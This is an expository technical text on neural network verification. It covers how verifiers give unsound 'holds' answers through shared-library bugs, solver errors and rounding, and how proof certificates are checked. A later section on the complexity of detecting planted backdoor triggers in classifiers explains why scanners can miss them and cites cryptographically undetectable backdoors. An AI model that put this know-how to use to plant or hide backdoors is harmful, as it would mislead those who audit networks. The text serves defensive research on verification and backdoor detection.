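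## When a verifier's answer can be wrong

A "holds" answer is reliable only if the algorithm is sound, the program implements it correctly, and the deployed network computes the function that the verifier analysed. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

Some tools, such as SobolBox, are unsound by design. Ladner and colleagues report that on a 2026 competition benchmark of image generators, the leading tools found 12 counterexamples, while SobolBox found 10 and received two penalties. It probably returned "holds" on the other two. Users of such a tool know about the risk, whereas a bug in a tool meant to be sound can go unnoticed for years.

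### Tests with known answers

A false "holds" is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample, and on hard queries nobody may have found one. In 2023, Marabou returned "holds" on every query in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute it. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou called. This is another reason to be cautious about ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026.

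In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created queries whose answers they knew in advance. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the corners of the input boxes and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept a query only if strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find its counterexample. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. They mixed in 260 ordinary queries so that developers could not assume every query has a counterexample.

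The table shows how many of the hidden counterexamples each verifier missed while returning "holds", for the three kinds of network where this happened.

| Verifier | Average pooling (20) | Tanh activations (18) | Vision transformers (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
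| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling slides a window over an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it silently produced wrong bounds for networks where it doesn't. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if they share code. Marabou's developers suspected the link to an external solver again, but the exact cause is unknown.

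No verifier returned "holds" on any of the other 148 counterexamples, most of which were in plain ReLU networks. This is only partly reassuring, because a verifier also passed the test if it reached the 100-second time limit.

The 2026 competition included a version with 60 queries. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 of them and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT received eight. The competition penalizes invalid counterexamples as well as false "holds" answers, so these nine penalties are not necessarily soundness errors.

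SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, has known answers because it is built from logical formulas whose satisfiability is known. It encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, as networks with one hidden layer. A query holds exactly when its formula is unsatisfiable. Each network has a second output that is positive whenever an input is fractional. A counterexample must keep this output at or below zero, so only true-or-false assignments count.

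α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly in 2026. Agate received 42 penalties, SuperSimple 14 and CORA one. Agate's fit the bug in its counterexample files mentioned earlier. CORA's penalty was on a satisfiable formula, because it answered all the unsatisfiable ones correctly. It either returned "holds" or supplied an invalid counterexample.

SAT ReLU is a weaker test for false "holds" answers than SoundnessBench, because its counterexamples are easy to find. Even SobolBox, which never attempts a proof, found 49 of the 50. A tool that finds a counterexample straight away never runs its proof code on that query, so the query can't reveal a bug in that code.

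### Rounding errors

Even a program without bugs can give wrong answers because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and −100. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 = 100.4 rounds to 100, and subtracting 100 leaves 0. If it adds 100 and −100 first, the result is 0.4. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, adding 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ likewise gives 0 in one order and 1 in the other. If the sum were a margin, the two classes would tie in one order but not in the other.

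Verifiers can protect their own calculations by rounding outwards, with every lower bound rounded down and every upper bound rounded up. Working from left to right, the three-digit sum then lies between 100 and 101 after the first step and between 0 and 1 at the end, a range that contains the exact answer, 0.4. The bounds always contain the exact value, whatever order the verifier uses. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for their tool on ordinary processors, but not on graphics processors.

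Verifiers that depend on an optimisation solver are more exposed to rounding errors, because the solver adds its own. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues published a network designed to trigger such errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* reports that three verifiers that use optimisation gave wrong answers on this network: MIPVerify (the tool by Tjeng and colleagues), MN-BaB and RefinePoly. DeepPoly and DeepZ, which only propagate bounds, did not.

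### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Bounds on a network's exact output may not cover what the network computes when deployed. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds are correct in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they are correct for every output the network can produce in its deployment environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. On parallel hardware, this order can vary between runs, so a single input may have several possible outputs, all of which the bounds must cover for the verifier to be practically sound.

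The three-digit sum shows that theoretical soundness is not enough. If the verifier subtracts first, it never has to round, and both its bounds are 0.4. They are correct for the exact sum, but the deployed network may add from left to right and get 0. Interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same fixed order and number format as the deployed network, but they may not be if the order is unknown. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always produce the lowest possible result, and according to the study, finding the order that does is probably NP-hard. Zonotopes and backward linear bounds don't avoid the problem, because for a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic.

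The study then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. It used networks designed to behave differently depending on the number format or the order of additions. Most of these networks classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. A verifier passed a test only if it certified none of the first 100 images.

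| What changes the network's behaviour | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| number format | 0 of 10 |
| order of additions, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| order of additions, harder to detect | 4 of 10 |
| order of additions, hardest to detect | 0 of 10 |

The study attributes the four passes in the third row to luck, since none of these methods guarantees practical soundness. The last row is more debatable because that network behaved normally in all eight environments the study tried. The verifiers failed only in the sense that a different order of additions would have changed the network's behaviour.

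These results show that a deployed network can behave completely differently from the verified model, but they don't show how often this happens by accident. In an ordinary trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the margins, so they should matter only when the smallest margin is close to zero. Someone who receives a network from an untrusted source can't count on this.

### Running the counterexample

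Running the network on a counterexample shows whether it is real, even if the verifier's algorithm or code has errors. If this check runs in the environment where the network will be used, a confirmed counterexample also shows that the deployed network fails.

It is difficult to decide how to handle rounding. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small amount. At ε = 1.2499995, the two-input network's smallest margin is 0.000001, so the query holds. With a tolerance of one millionth, the input (1.2500005, 0) would also be acceptable. Its second score is 2.500001 and its first is 2.5, so "holds" and "violated" would both be correct answers.

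Since 2026, inputs have had to satisfy their constraints exactly. The organisers run the network in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. A tool avoids a penalty if its counterexample's outputs miss their constraints by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample does not count against another tool that answered "holds". The verdict can still depend on the choice of software when a counterexample is very close to the boundary.

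### Proofs that a small program can check

No single input can confirm a "holds" answer, but a verifier can output a proof for another program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that this is more realistic than proving the verifier itself correct, since verifiers are complex programs optimised for speed. Users then need to trust only the checker, which is much simpler.

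The proofs come from linear-programming duality. If a list of linear inequalities Av ≤ b has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees non-negative multipliers λ, one for each inequality, with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. Multiplying each inequality by its multiplier and adding the results cancels every unknown and leaves a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −0.5. Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, although finding them requires a solver.

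For the two-input network at ε = 1, a counterexample would need h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. Branch and bound proved the query with three leaves, and each has a short proof:

| Leaf | What the network gives | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 off | h₁ + h₂ ≤ ½x₁ − ½x₂ + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |
| both on | h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |
| neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + x₂ | (x₁ ≤ 1) and (x₂ ≤ 1) | h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 |

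The checker confirms the arithmetic in each leaf and that the leaves cover every case. The leaf with neuron 1 off also uses the upper line of the triangle relaxation for h₂, so its proof must justify the bounds −2 and 2 used to construct that line. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the term "bound-tightening lemmas" for bounds that a verifier deduces from the activation functions, and the proof includes a justification for each lemma it uses.

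Solvers work in floating point, so their multipliers may be slightly wrong and the unknowns may not cancel exactly. A variant of Farkas' lemma, stated in *PICID* (2025), gets round this by using the lower and upper bounds on every variable. In the "both on" leaf, write s for the second score, which must be at least 2.5. The network gives three equations:

- h₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0
- h₂ − x₁ + x₂ = 0
- s − h₁ − h₂ = 0

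Adding them gives s − 2x₁ = 0, which is impossible because s − 2x₁ is at least 0.5. If the solver returned 1.001 instead of 1 as the second multiplier, the left side would be s + 0.001h₂ − 2.001x₁ + 0.001x₂. This is at least 0.498, so the proof would still be valid. The solver's rounding can't make a checker accept a false proof if the checker does this calculation exactly.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) both require the multipliers to be exact fractions. The second paper works through an example with two neurons, whose outputs z₁ and z₂ are at most ¼ each, and a margin of ½ − z₁ − z₂. Its certificate rules out only margins of −1/12 or less, because the method can't express "less than zero" directly. The certificate alone doesn't rule out margins between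 −1/12 and 0, although adding the two bounds shows that the margin is never negative. Users should check exactly which statement such a certificate proves.

Proof checking is well developed for only a few tools. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), work on Marabou led to the first proof checker for neural network verification that has itself been proved correct. Marabou's proofs cover several piecewise-linear activation functions, including ReLU. Ladner and colleagues also cite a paper by NeuralSAT's developers on generating and checking proofs, but they describe requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.

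### What the proofs cost

Producing the multipliers need not take much extra time, because a verifier can construct them while it solves each linear program. Checking a leaf is also much faster than solving it. The main drawback is the size of the proof, which needs a list of multipliers for every leaf and takes longer to check as it grows. A search with 100,000 leaves and 10,000 multipliers per leaf would produce a billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. Lists of mostly zeros would take less space, while exact fractions could take more.

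Lemmas can make some proofs far shorter. For the ten copies of the two-input network, proving h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 as a lemma for each copy would replace the 59,049 leaves with 30. But no proof format can keep every proof short unless NP = coNP, as explained earlier.

Proofs can also speed up the search. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* shows how to turn a leaf's proof into a learned clause, like NeuralSAT's, that includes only the neuron states the proof used.

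A checked proof protects against mistakes in the verifier's algorithm, search and arithmetic, but only if the checker starts from the right constraints. If it takes them from the verifier, it could accept a valid proof about the wrong network. The average-pooling bug could have passed such a check. A checker should therefore build the constraints itself from the network file. Even then, the proof is about the network in exact arithmetic, so it may not hold for the deployed network.

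### Covering the deployed network

One way to close that gap is to fix the deployment environment and have the verifier use exactly the same number format, rounding rules and order of additions. The certificate then applies only to that environment. In the deployment study, processing 10 images at a time instead of 1 on the same graphics processor raised one test network's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

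A verifier could also allow for every possible order at once. A textbook result bounds the rounding error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, by about n · u times the sum of their absolute values. Here u is the largest relative error from rounding one number, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit single precision. With 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006. Widening the bounds for every neuron by this much would cover all orders, if the verifier knew the number format. For networks with enormous weights, the bounds would become too wide to certify anything, which is the right outcome if rounding can change the class.

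Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, so additions are exact and their order doesn't matter, as long as no sum overflows. Products still need rounding, but the error has a known limit. Exact verification is still coNP-complete for fixed-point networks, but a certificate can describe the calculation that the hardware performs.

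## Backdoor detection compared with robustness certification

Even a valid robustness certificate does not rule out a backdoor. Suppose a verifier has certified a network at ℓ∞ distance 0.1 around every image in a test set. Turning a 3×3 corner of one of these images from black to white changes nine pixels by 1 each, far more than the certified 0.1. If an attacker supplied some of the training data, that white corner may be a trigger, a fixed pattern that makes the network output a chosen class whatever the rest of the image shows.

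A verifier can check whether a proposed pattern is a trigger, but showing that a network has no trigger requires ruling out every possible pattern. This additional search seems to make backdoor detection harder than certification, although how much harder depends on the definition of a backdoor.

### The trigger problem

Wurm's preprint of September 2026 turns backdoor detection into a yes-or-no question. An instance consists of a ReLU network and four further items:

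- a set I of input coordinates, called the patch
- a finite alphabet G of values that each patched coordinate can take
- a region A of inputs, described by linear inequalities
- a target class j

The question is whether the following holds:

there is a choice τ of values from G for the patch such that, for every x in A, the network gives class j to x once τ has overwritten its patched coordinates.

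A robustness query has only the second half of this form, the claim that for every x within ε of x̄, the class of x is c. The trigger problem puts a "there is" before the "for every".

For any particular τ, checking whether the patch is a trigger is a robustness query. We take A to be the box in which every pixel lies between 0 and 1. The patched pixels are constants, so we can add their effect to the first layer's biases and delete those inputs. Then we run the smaller network on a mid-grey image. If the class is not j, the patch is not a trigger. Otherwise, the patch is a trigger exactly when the smaller network is robust at that image up to ℓ∞ distance ½.

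### Why the trigger problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete

Membership in Σ₂ᵖ is easy to show. A patch is a short list of values from G, so an algorithm can guess one and check it with one call to a coNP oracle.

To prove hardness, Wurm starts from a version of 3-SAT with two groups of variables, u₁, u₂, … and v₁, v₂, …. The problem is to decide whether the u-variables can be set so that no setting of the v-variables makes every clause true. Marro and Lombardi credit Stockmeyer (1976) with proving that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

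The translation reuses the clause-counting network from the coNP-hardness proof. Class 1 again has the score M, which counts true clauses, and class 2 has the constant score m − ½, where m is the number of clauses. The patch consists of the inputs for the u-variables, the alphabet is {0, 1}, the region contains all real inputs and the target is class 2. A patch is then a setting of the u-variables, and there are two cases:

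- If the setting makes the formula unsatisfiable, take any input that carries the patch and round it. Rounding does not change the patched coordinates, since they are already 0 or 1, so the rounded input is an assignment with the same setting and at most m − 1 true clauses. M never exceeds the number of clauses that are true after rounding. So M ≤ m − 1, class 2 wins on every input, and the patch is a trigger.
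- If the formula is still satisfiable under the setting, some values of the v-variables make all m clauses true. On that input M = m, class 1 wins, and the patch is not a trigger.

The network therefore has a trigger exactly when the answer to the original question is yes. A program can build the network in time proportional to the length of the formula.

For example, the formula (u or v) and (u or not v), with u as the patch, has two clauses, so class 2 has the score 1.5. With u = 0, each clause depends on v alone. At most one of the values of "v" and "not v" is positive, and neither exceeds 1, so M is at most 1 for every real v. The network therefore outputs class 2 for every v, which makes u = 0 a trigger. With u = 1, both clauses are true whatever v is, so M = 2 and the network outputs class 1 on every such input.

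The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. Consider (u or v) and (not u or not v), which is true when exactly one of the variables is true:

| Patch | M at v = 0 | M at v = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 1 | 2 |
| u = 1 | 2 | 1 |

For each value of v, one of the two patches keeps M below 1.5 and so forces class 2, but neither patch does so for both values. The attacker has to choose a trigger before knowing which image will carry it, so this network has no trigger in the alphabet {0, 1}.

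Wurm also studies the problem with the quantifiers reversed, asking whether every input in a region has some small change that alters its class. A network with this property is nowhere robust in that region. He places the problem in Π₂ᵖ, the class of "for all, there is" questions, but leaves open whether it is complete for that class.

### Scanning with a robustness verifier

Could someone still detect backdoors by calling a robustness verifier a reasonable number of times? Wurm argues that no method of this kind can always give the right answer. The argument has four steps:

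1. A complete verifier decides every robustness query. Suppose generously that it does so in a single step, which makes it a coNP oracle.
2. A scanner that calls it polynomially many times, and does polynomial work between calls, solves problems in Pᴺᴾ. This is the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer with an oracle for NP or, equivalently, coNP.
3. The trigger problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If such a scanner decided it, every question in Σ₂ᵖ would be in Pᴺᴾ.
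4. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, with every level above the first equal to Pᴺᴾ.

The last step works because an algorithm can flip its final answer, so the complement of any question in Pᴺᴾ is also in Pᴺᴾ. If Σ₂ᵖ were equal to Pᴺᴾ, one could therefore rewrite every "there is, for all" question as a "for all, there is" question and vice versa. Any question with three or more alternating quantifiers would then reduce to one with two.

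Complexity theorists generally expect that the hierarchy does not collapse, but nobody has proved it. The completeness theorem is unconditional, but Wurm's description of backdoor detection as provably harder than certification is slightly too strong, because the comparison depends on this conjecture. If P = NP, for example, both problems are solvable in polynomial time.

The first step, however, makes the problem look easier than it is in practice, because each call to a real verifier can be slow or return "unknown".

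Like the earlier hardness results, the comparison concerns worst cases. A particular trigger question can be much easier than a particular robustness query, for instance when the network ignores the patch. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a different kind of result. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant certain backdoors so that no efficient method can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one.

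### Exponentially many calls are enough

A scanner can always check every patch in turn. With |G| values per pixel and k pixels in the patch, this takes |G|ᵏ calls to the verifier. For a 3×3 greyscale patch, the number of calls depends heavily on the alphabet:

| Values per pixel | Possible patches | Time at a million queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2⁹ = 512 | 0.0005 seconds |
| 4 | 2¹⁸ = 262,144 | 0.26 seconds |
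| 16 | 2³⁶, about 69 billion | 19 hours |
| 256 | 2⁷², about 4.7 × 10²¹ | 150 million years |

Every current verifier is far slower than this on image classifiers. At one query per minute, checking even the 512 black-and-white patches would take eight and a half hours.

A scanner can often make fewer calls to the verifier than this. An input on which one patch fails may also rule out many others, and running the network on that input with each patch is much faster than verification. But unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no such shortcut reduces the number of calls to a polynomial on every network.

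In the hardness proof, the patch covers all the u-variables, so it grows with the formula. If the patch instead has a fixed number of pixels, say nine, then |G|⁹ is polynomial in the size of the alphabet and the argument about oracle calls no longer applies.

In this case the problem drops to coNP. We can give each of the 512 black-and-white patches its own copy of the network, with its own inputs, and ask whether, for every combination of inputs, at least one copy outputs class j. If some patch is a trigger, its copy always outputs j. Otherwise every patch has a counterexample, and when each copy is given its own counterexample, none of them outputs j. So a single "for all" question about a network 512 times as large settles whether there is a trigger.

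For small patches, then, backdoor detection is no harder than certification in terms of complexity class. It can still be impractical, since the combined network would have 2⁷² copies in the 256-value case. This obstacle is a huge constant, which the Σ₂ᵖ theorem does not explain.

### Triggers with real-valued pixels

Wurm's proof fails if patched pixels can take any real value. His counterexample amounts to the formula (u or not u), which is true for both values of u. The formula has one clause, so class 2 has the score ½. At u = 0 and u = 1 the clause count is 1 and the network outputs class 1, so it has no trigger in the alphabet {0, 1}. At u = ½ the clause-counting network gives both "u" and "not u" the value 0, so the count is 0, the network outputs class 2, and ½ is a trigger. For u between 0 and 1 the count is |2u − 1|, so every value strictly between ¼ and ¾ is a trigger.

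The formula (u or v) and (not u or not v) fails in the same way. With u = ½, the two clauses reduce to "v" and "not v", so M is at most 1 and class 2 wins for every v. An attacker restricted to 0 and 1 has to make either "u" or "not u" true. Setting u to ½ makes both false, which is never worse for the attacker.

The same fractional values were harmless in the coNP-hardness proof, where the input's role was to make M large and fractional values only lower it. In the trigger problem the attacker wants M to be small, so this lowering effect breaks the proof for that problem.

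A finite alphabet does not by itself prevent abstention. In an 8-bit image, a pixel of brightness 128 has value 128/255, about 0.502, which is well inside the range of false triggers. The theorem is still correct, because the alphabet is part of the instance and the proof uses {0, 1}. But the proof as written does not show that the problem is hard for 8-bit images.

Wurm shows that the real-valued problem is also in Σ₂ᵖ, by Sontag's theorem, and lists its hardness as open. A small change to the network seems to settle the question. For each patched input u, define

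p(u) = ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(u − ½) + ReLU(u − 1).

This is the distance from u to the nearer of 0 and 1 when u lies between them, and zero otherwise. We then add 2m · p(u) to the score of class 1 for every patched input. This leaves the scores unchanged for patches of 0s and 1s, so every such trigger still works.

Suppose a patch contains fractional values and rounding it gives a patch that is not a trigger. Then some values of the v-variables make all m clauses true after rounding. Before rounding, a clause that relies on a patched input u has value at least 1 − 2p(u), and a clause with a true v-literal has value 1. If p is the largest of the p(u), the values of the m clauses sum to at least m − 2mp. The penalty adds at least 2mp to the score of class 1, so that score is at least m. This exceeds m − ½, so the fractional patch is not a trigger either.

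With this change, a fractional patch succeeds only if its rounded version does. The score of class 1 for (u or not u) becomes exactly 1 at every real u, which removes the false triggers. The argument would make the real-valued problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and it also covers 8-bit pixels and any other alphabet that contains 0 and 1. It is not in Wurm's preprint, so it deserves an independent check.

Some scanners search for a trigger by gradient descent over continuous pixel values, and they sometimes report patterns that nobody planted. Wurm suggests that, as with the false triggers here, the search may settle on values such as ½ that no real trigger could have. This could happen when real triggers can use only a few pixel values, as with black-and-white stickers. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary photographs, where mid-grey is a possible pixel value.

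### Networks that are innocent but count as positive

A network that always outputs class j is a positive instance of the trigger problem, because every patch forces class j. So is a network that applies a sensible rule to the patched area. For example, if the patch covers the whole image, any correctly classified picture of a cat in the chosen alphabet is a trigger for the class "cat".

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a classifier to reject papers. The classifier rejects one paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and would do so whatever else the paper contained. These two features force the decision just as a trigger would, but they may be the journal's policy. One cannot tell from the weights alone whether someone planted a rule maliciously.

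We can exclude the constant network by also requiring that some input without the patch gets a class other than j. The problem stays in Σ₂ᵖ, because the initial existential quantifier can cover both this input and the patch.

It also stays hard. Add a new variable w to every clause and include it in the patch. Every input with w = 1 makes all the clauses true and gets class 1, so the network is never constant. A trigger must set w = 0, which restores the original formula. The example (u or v) and (u or not v) has this structure, where u is w and the original formula is the contradiction (v) and (not v).

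The claim that backdoor detection is harder therefore does not depend on trivial networks. But excluding them cannot define which rules are malicious and which are legitimate, so even a perfect solver for the trigger problem would flag some legitimate networks.

### When the position of the patch is unknown

Wurm's problem specifies which pixels the patch covers, but someone who receives a suspicious network normally does not know this. For a square patch of known size, the scanner can try every position. A 3×3 patch fits into a 28×28 MNIST image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, so trying them all multiplies the work by 676 but does not change the complexity class.

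An attacker could also scatter the patched pixels anywhere. The choice of pixels is then part of the initial "there is", so the problem remains in Σ₂ᵖ. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that such a problem can be Σ₂ᵖ-complete even when only the positions are chosen and the values are fixed. Their problem takes a ReLU network with inputs of 0 or 1, a particular input x and a number k. The task is to decide whether there is a set of at most k coordinates such that every input matching x on those coordinates gets the same class as x.

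They also proved that checking a given set is coNP-complete. The same increase in complexity from checking to finding was therefore known for ReLU networks six years before Wurm's theorem, although for explanations instead of backdoors. For a perceptron, a linear classifier with no hidden layer, both checking and finding take polynomial time.

Settling for a set larger than the smallest does not help much. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied Boolean circuits, which can be treated as special cases of neural networks. They looked for small sets of inputs that fix the output with a given probability when the remaining inputs are random. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α > 0, where d is the total number of inputs. With 784 inputs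 and α = 0.1, that factor is about 400.

### When a trigger works on most inputs

The requirement that a trigger succeed on every input affects the comparison with certification most. Consider the ten clauses (u or v₁), …, (u or v₁₀), with u as the patch. At u = 0, the count reaches the rival's score of 9.5 only if every vᵢ is close to 1. This patch forces class 2 on 1,023 of the 1,024 assignments to the v-variables, and the exceptions fill less than a trillionth of the unit box. At u = 1, all the clauses are true, so that patch fails too. The correct answer to the trigger question is therefore "no", although most people would call u = 0 a highly effective trigger.

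Trained networks are likely to have exceptions of this kind, because adversarial examples are common and the region can include every pattern of noise. A "no" answer to the trigger problem is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

Definitions that allow exceptions lead to quite different complexity classes. The last two rows of this table cover Wäldchen and colleagues' problem, where one chooses which inputs to fix instead of what values to give them.

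| Where the fixed values must succeed | Complexity of deciding whether a suitable choice exists |
|---|---|
| every input in the region | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| a required share of a given list of images | in NP |
| at least a share δ of all inputs, exactly | NPᴾᴾ-complete |
| at least a share δ, with a tolerance below δ | in NPᴮᴾᴾ |

The second row is closest to how researchers usually measure backdoors. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) specify the trigger's size and the target class, and ask whether such a trigger can reach a success rate θ. Their procedure includes a check for a trigger that succeeds on every image in a given set. Wurm calls their problem essentially the same as his and presents his theorem as a lower bound for their procedure.

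That does not follow when the images are given as a list, because an algorithm can guess the patch, run the network on each image and count the successes in polynomial time. The definition no longer has a "for all" over unlisted inputs, so the problem is in NP. On this definition, looking for a backdoor is no harder than looking for an adversarial example, at least in terms of complexity classes. However, the answer applies only to the listed images.

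In the third row, by contrast, measuring success exactly over all inputs makes the search at least as hard as the original problem and probably harder. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) states NPᴾᴾ-completeness for every δ from ½ up to, but not including, 1. PP is the class of questions about whether more than half of all possible choices satisfy a condition, and NPᴾᴾ adds a guess before such a question. The comparison with the original problem rests on a theorem of Toda, which implies that NPᴾᴾ contains the entire polynomial hierarchy.

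Exact measurement is difficult even for a single patch. Barceló and colleagues showed that when part of a ReLU network's input is fixed, counting the ways to fill in the rest that produce a given class is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems about counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) proved that similar counting is #P-hard for networks whose weights are all 1 or −1, and built a tool that estimates the counts with guaranteed accuracy.

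They tried it on MNIST images reduced to 100 black-or-white pixels, where 2⁹⁶ images could carry a trigger. The trigger's success rate on test images could differ significantly from its success rate over all 2⁹⁶ images. So results on a list of images may be a poor guide to results over the whole input space, and vice versa.

The last row is more encouraging. Suppose a scanner must accept any choice that succeeds on at least 99% of inputs and reject any that succeeds on at most 98%, and may give either answer in between. It can then estimate the success rate of a guessed choice from random samples. Wäldchen and colleagues found that such a gap reduces the complexity of their problem to NPᴮᴾᴾ, where the oracle answers only questions in BPP, which a randomised algorithm could answer quickly. Most researchers expect that BPP equals P, in which case NPᴮᴾᴾ equals NP.

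The claim that backdoor detection is harder than certification therefore holds for triggers that never fail, and becomes stronger if a scanner must measure partial success exactly. It no longer holds if a small error in the measured success rate is acceptable. The scanner then has to search over patches, which is still NP-hard in general but does not require a proof about every input.

### Robust training has the same form

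Training a network to be robust is another "there is, for all" problem, because it means finding a set of weights for which the network gives the same class to every input near x̄. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether such weights exist is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for robustness at a single point. They assume that inputs have fixed precision and that each instance includes a rule defining which sets of weights are valid.

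Their hardness proof also starts from a formula with two groups of variables. The u-variables become adjustable network parameters restricted to 0 or 1, and the v-variables become inputs. As in their proof about attacks, the network outputs class 1 wherever the formula is true after rounding, except at the centre. A choice of parameters makes the network robust exactly when no setting of the v-variables satisfies the formula.

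Setting the parameter u to 0 makes the formula (u or v) and (u or not v) false for every v, so the network is robust. With u = 1 the formula is always true, and every input except the centre gets class 1. The patch value that worked as a trigger is now the parameter value that makes the network robust, because a solution to either problem is a value of u that keeps the class constant for every v.

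(The printed definition says that *if* the weights are valid, the network must be robust. Any invalid set of weights would satisfy this, so the proof rightly requires weights that are valid *and* make the network robust.)

Marro and Lombardi suggest that the theorem explains why attackers keep breaking new defences. An attacker has to find one counterexample, which is an NP problem, while a defender has to find weights for which no counterexample exists. They note that logical formulas with "there is, for all" quantifiers are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary SAT problems, and expect robust training to be similar.

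The restriction on the weights limits how much this explains. In ordinary training, a developer can always choose weights that make the network constant and therefore robust, so the answer to the unrestricted question is always "yes". Marro and Lombardi note that robust training usually also requires a minimum accuracy, but they make no assumption about it. Their problem is hard because the valid parameters have to encode a formula, and their theorem does not address the difficulty that the accuracy requirement creates in real training.

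A "there is, for all" problem can also help the defender. Marro and Lombardi propose Counter-Attack, a defence that runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags the input if a point within distance ε has a different class. If an attacker changes the class by moving x to a point x′ within ε, then x itself is a counterexample for x′, so the defence flags x′.

To get past the defence, the attacker has to move further than ε and find an input that has the wrong class and is robust up to distance ε. For the two-input network with centre (0, 0) and ε = 1, the nearest inputs in class 2 lie just beyond ℓ∞ distance 1.25, but the nearest unflagged ones lie just beyond 2.25. Finding such an input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general, while running the defence only requires solving an NP-hard problem. Marro and Lombardi expect the defence to be easy to fool in practice if the attacker can move much further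 than ε.

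## How robustness verifiers are used to look for backdoors

A robustness certificate rules out some backdoors directly. Suppose a network assigns an image x to a class other than j, and a verifier has certified x up to distance ε. Then a trigger that moves x by at most ε can't change its class, so it can't force class j on every input. Certificates for many images also limit how often such a trigger succeeds. If 94% of the test images outside class j have certificates at distance ε, a trigger that moves every image by at most ε works on at most 6% of those images.

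Whether a trigger is small enough depends on the distance measure, as two triggers for a 28×28 MNIST image show:

| Trigger | Pixels changed | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| white 3×3 square on a black corner | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| faint pattern that changes every pixel by 5/255 | 784 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

An ℓ∞ certificate with radius 0.1 rules out the faint pattern but not the square. An ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 3 to rule out the square, and a ball of that size also contains images in which every pixel has changed by 0.107. On a colour image the square changes 27 values, so its ℓ2 distance is 5.2, much larger than the radii at which randomised smoothing certified many ImageNet images.

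*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also concludes that certification covers backdoors that act as small perturbations, but not physical backdoors or those triggered by the content of a scene.

### Letting only the patch vary

For patches, a verifier can use a better region than a ball by fixing the rest of the image and letting only the nine patched pixels vary, each between 0 and 1. If the network never outputs class j in this region, no patch in that position can make it classify that image as j. This reverses the earlier check, which fixed the patch and let the image vary, so a single query now covers every real-valued patch in that position.

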